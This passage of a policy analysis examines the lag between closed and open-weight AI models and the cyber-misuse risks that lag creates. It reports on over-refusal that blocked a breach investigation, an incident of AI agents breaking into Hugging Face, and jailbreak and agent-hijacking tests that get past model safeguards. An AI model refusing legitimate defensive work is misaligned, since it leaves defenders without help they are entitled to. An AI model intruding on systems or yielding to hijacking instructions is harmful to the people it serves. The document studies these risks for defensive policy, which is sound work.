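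Beijing has not used the rules to stop releases so far. Exporters have had to register some transfers since 16 October. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with state television and quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the requirement began. But registration gives the government an opportunity to intervene, and Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), leaders of Chinese developers report no pressure to close their models, but the society thinks their commitment to open weights may be less durable than they believe.

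American officials have considered restricting the use of Chinese AI in the United States. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department examined putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. In July 2026 the administration was weighing procurement limits and security warnings instead. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies objected to "premature restrictions" in an open letter (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. Zhou found no Entity List action by mid-October.

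The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from US companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). If the review delays closed models, the exemption could slightly shorten the measured lag of open-weight models behind them.

An American ban on Chinese models would reduce their use in the United States more than it would change the lag, because Chinese developers could still publish them and people elsewhere could still download them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Lambert calls bans on open models impossible to implement, because another country would eventually train and release a similar model.

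### Results to watch for in 2027

A simple test of whether the gap is closing is how soon an open-weight model passes Fable 5.2's score of 368 on the Progress Index. Among the models Raschka lists, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to pass Fable 5, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the same delay would put the date in early April 2027. The other dates in the table are rough cut-offs about two to three months before and after that.

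| Forecast | First open-weight model to pass 368 | Other results that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | Before February 2027 | An open-weight model leads on held-out tests as well as public ones |
| Steady | Around April 2027 | New releases stay four to six months behind on ECI |
| Widening | After June 2027 | The wait on private tests grows beyond ten months |

If the date were late, it should also be checked whether Chinese developers had strong models whose weights they no longer published. If those closed models were still only a few months behind the American ones, the delay would be due to release policy or money rather than a loss of ability.

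## Safeguard tests and the time before capabilities spread

If open-weight models stay about as far behind as they are now, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will reach open-weight models within months. Developers of closed models screen conversations with classifiers, monitor accounts, ban customers and train the models to refuse harmful requests. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove that training. Tests of refusals therefore show how much misuse an open-weight model allows before anyone tampers with it.

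### What open-weight models refuse

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its abilities. It wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose and tried them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, each lasting up to 300 turns. Those tasks state no malicious purpose, and a company testing its own software might ask for the same work. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the help could be used for.

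GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct, so the results don't show how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an email or document contains hidden instructions that turn an AI agent against its user. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed models. That search covered only one attack goal and one way of delivering the instructions.

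In a starker result from the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's cyber tasks, like those in ExploitBench, had no stated malicious purpose.

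Frequent refusals also hinder defenders. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards kept American models from helping with the investigation, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections that Z.ai adds to its hosted service, while the American models had the safeguards that ordinary customers face. This compares a downloaded model with a guarded service, which is the right comparison for judging what changes when an ability spreads. Guarded services are vulnerable too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of jailbreaks that each work on many kinds of request. The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once, which isn't possible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded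 copies.

Later open-weight models have shown the same weakness. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor its work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The screening and monitoring don't cover privately run copies. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a rival's model with its own, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 support the same conclusion.

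### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, meaning a period in which society can prepare. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between following the most advanced AI and keeping one fixed ability away from criminals. A government can do the first by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. The second is harder because the ability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

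Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) present a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Performance is p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute, and f rises over time as chips and methods improve. As f rises, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again (the performance effect). New dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the biggest spenders and then spread to other developers.

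If the cost of an ability falls g-fold a year, a developer with 1/k of the original budget can afford it after ln k / ln g years. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing power per dollar about every two years. Combining this with the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated gives g ≈ 8.5. A developer with a tenth of the budget would then wait about 13 months, and one with a thousandth just over three years.

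Open weights remove most of that wait. Once one well-funded developer catches up and publishes its model, a group that could never have afforded to train it can use it immediately. Small groups therefore trail the frontier by only as long as the fastest developer willing to publish does. That lag has been four to six months on ECI and, by Epoch AI's October estimate, six to seven months in cybersecurity.

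The performance effect gives defenders a chance. Pilz and colleagues argue that companies with stronger models can find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work where attack is inherently easier than defence. Their example is a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

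Defences therefore do not have to involve AI. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Most of these would probably take years, much longer than any recent lag. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make already public models more dangerous.

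### When four, seven or ten months is enough

In cybersecurity, defenders have to get access to the new closed model or its findings, fix the flaws, and get the fixes installed. The buffer is long enough if they finish before a comparable open-weight model arrives. The durations in this table are illustrative assumptions.

| Software | Access + fixing + installing (months) | Total | Shortest lag that is enough |
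|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 + 2 + 0.5 | 3.5 | Four months |
| Company servers with quarterly maintenance | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 | Seven months |
| Shared component that many products must adopt separately | 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 | Ten months |
| Hospital or factory equipment | 1 + 3 + 12 | 16 | None of the three |

On these assumptions, shortening the lag from ten months to four would leave browsers safe but expose company servers and shared components. Hospital equipment would be exposed in every case, so it would need other protection, such as being cut off from the internet.

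AI has already made the fixing stage much faster. After getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's developers attribute the increase to better models and better ways of directing them.

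Installing fixes is slower, and a fix can itself help attackers. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, then target people who haven't updated. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect those users. Anthropic found that this comparison no longer requires scarce expertise. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Without access to the source code, it also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Anthropic's public models could also build some when their safeguards were turned off.

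Open-weight models can now also build exploits from fixes that are public but have not yet reached users. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 did this for Firefox at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Once a fix is public, defenders may have only days or weeks to get it to users, even if the next open-weight model is months away.

### How the buffer worked out for the models of April 2026

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

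By December, open-weight models had roughly reached the April level at building exploits. The table gives ExploitBench scores as percentages, and a dash means there is no score from that tester.

| Model | Access | CAISI, July | Z.ai, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | – | 32.2 |
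| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | – | 54.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | – | 78.0 |

Z.ai's figures, from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, put GLM-5.3's score well above GPT-5.5's and just below Mythos Preview's. Comparing scores from different testers is risky, but Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 and K3 almost exactly match the 24% and 32% in the joint British and American test. Anthropic's comparison also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

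The evidence is weaker for complete attacks on a network. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. Kimi K3 had completed UK AISI's 32-step attack only once in ten runs. So it is unclear whether any open-weight model had matched the April models on long attacks by December.

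Defenders had a buffer of about 143 days, or 4.7 months, for exploit-building. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights about two weeks later. Some partners had a head start of a few weeks, but the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June had only 87 days.

Fasano and colleagues report that partners in the project used this time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Under the assumptions above, 4.7 months is enough time to patch a browser but not company servers on a quarterly schedule. The browser result may be optimistic, since an Anthropic researcher later had GLM-5.3 build an attack on a popular browser using previously unknown flaws.

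On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on real targets, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The rise began soon after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the use of resold access means that open weights were not the only cause. The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Much of the damage may therefore depend less on how long capabilities take to spread than on whether organisations take precautions they already know about.

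### Limits on spread after release

Some models with published weights are too large to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each, roughly the combined memory of 12 top gaming graphics cards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture, on data-centre chips. An attacker could rent a server with such chips instead of buying one, or pay Z.ai to run the model at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens.

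Hosting restores some control, because the company running the model can monitor requests and close accounts. But customers can move to a less careful host, and an attacker who rents only the hardware can run the model without a host monitoring the conversations.

Attackers' lack of skill also limits serious attacks, though this limit is weakening. Kimi K3 attacked the simulated network only after someone had given it a way in and told it what to do. A real attacker also has to choose a target, avoid detection and use whatever the attack gains. The exploit tests don't cover most of this, so a model's score can rise much faster than the number of people able to carry out a serious attack.

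Smaller versions of a model need less hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model, under a permissive licence. In *a year to fix security*, the software engineer jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run it day and night, with hardly any human involvement, for almost any purpose. At 4 bits, its parameters would still fill the memory of about five gaming graphics cards, so "almost anyone" is too strong for home use, but a small criminal group could afford to run it.

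The next step down is a model that fits on one gaming graphics card. On general tests, such models have trailed the frontier by six to 12 months. If the same lag held for building exploits, they would match the frontier's April 2026 level between October 2026 and April 2027. It will probably take longer, because small models store fewer obscure technical facts and are less reliable over long tasks. But anyone can use a published model to train a small specialist model, and software that checks results automatically makes this training easier.

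### Release thresholds

Under one proposal, developers would test each model before release and keep its weights private if it exceeds a set level of danger. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. GLM-5.3 is an example of why the test should come after training. Z.ai meant to make the model better at finding flaws, but its score for exploiting them also more than doubled, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as unintended.

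Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body. Frontier developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would have little effect on open-weight models unless it covered them and Chinese developers took part. Washington's current voluntary review does not cover open-weight models.

Critics argue that thresholds can't hold for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. One developer that refuses to cooperate can release a model to everyone. Toner argues that keeping a fixed ability away from criminals indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and would still fail.

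These objections are strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a temporary threshold. Toner supports limited delays, and the table above shows that a few extra months could protect whole classes of software. A threshold would work best when few developers are close to reaching it. After GLM-5.3, withholding another model with the same exploit skills would achieve little.

### Filtering training data

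Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has less dangerous knowledge if its refusals fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted learning the material during further training on up to 300 million tokens of it, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a search engine could undo part of the protection.

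Filtering training data suits knowledge that consists of many specific facts a model can't infer. It is much less suited to exploit-building, because GLM-5.3 improved at building exploits through reinforcement learning on practice tasks, and the skills involved are largely those of a good programmer. A developer could leave the attack tasks out of training, but this would also make the model somewhat less useful to defenders.

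### Staged access and defence first

Z.ai staged access to GLM-5.3, first giving it to selected security partners in controlled environments and planning to release the weights two weeks later. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety to justify delaying the release of weights.

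The two-week delay lengthened the buffer from 4.2 months to 4.7, which makes no difference to any row of the table. A three-month delay would have extended it to about 7.2 months, enough for the company servers. A developer would find that much harder to accept, since a rival may release a better model in the meantime. Organisations outside the programme that want the model for defence would also have to wait longer for it.

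"Defence first" programmes try to make better use of the time before capabilities spread, rather than extend it. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak used frontier models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models could exploit them. Z.ai offers to scan open-source software for its maintainers with one of its GLM models. According to Axios, the company says these models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. jyn thinks Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good, but points out that both became paid products after their initial funding. That could exclude small projects and public services, even though many depend on old software and have few security staff.

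Papadatos doubts that defenders can keep up even with good tools, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. This is the best argument against relying on defence alone. It also applies to thresholds, which give hospitals more time but don't make them adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI models, not a replacement. The timeline supports that view, since a delay is useful only if someone installs fixes during it.

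### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models offer benefits that a guarded service can't fully match, such as privacy and a copy that no provider can withdraw. UK AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires direct access to the weights. Clark expects models like Kimi K3 to drive a boom in entrepreneurship and give more people AI that they control, though he also expects unforeseen harms.

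Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, but a hospital or small country that can't get into an American company's trusted-access programme may have no strong model to use except an open one.

The most careful version of the argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their framework has six steps:

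1. Identify the specific threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society can defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework for assessing marginal risk to earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was insufficient to establish that risk. Many studies showed that a model could help with something harmful, but not that it helped more than existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open weights let more people decide what AI behaviour is acceptable, encourage competition, and let outsiders examine the models. Restricting open weights gives up these benefits immediately, so supporters of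 a restriction should have to show what harm it prevents.

Under the framework, the evidence on GLM-5.3 is mixed. Attackers could already misuse closed models through jailbreaks and resold access, and ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the British agency saw. Both points suggest a modest marginal risk for well-run organisations. But GLM-5.3 more than doubled the exploit score of the previous GLM model, and testers could easily bypass its safeguards. An account ban also can't cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model. For organisations that are slow to install fixes, the added risk looks substantial.

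Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If reviewers compare each new open-weight model only with the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release appearing dangerous. They could catch this within the framework by also comparing each model with what was available a year or two earlier. Biology would still need its own assessment, because vaccines and DNA screening take longer to put in place than a browser update, and the cyber evidence is a poor guide to how much GLM-5.2's more detailed answers would help a novice.
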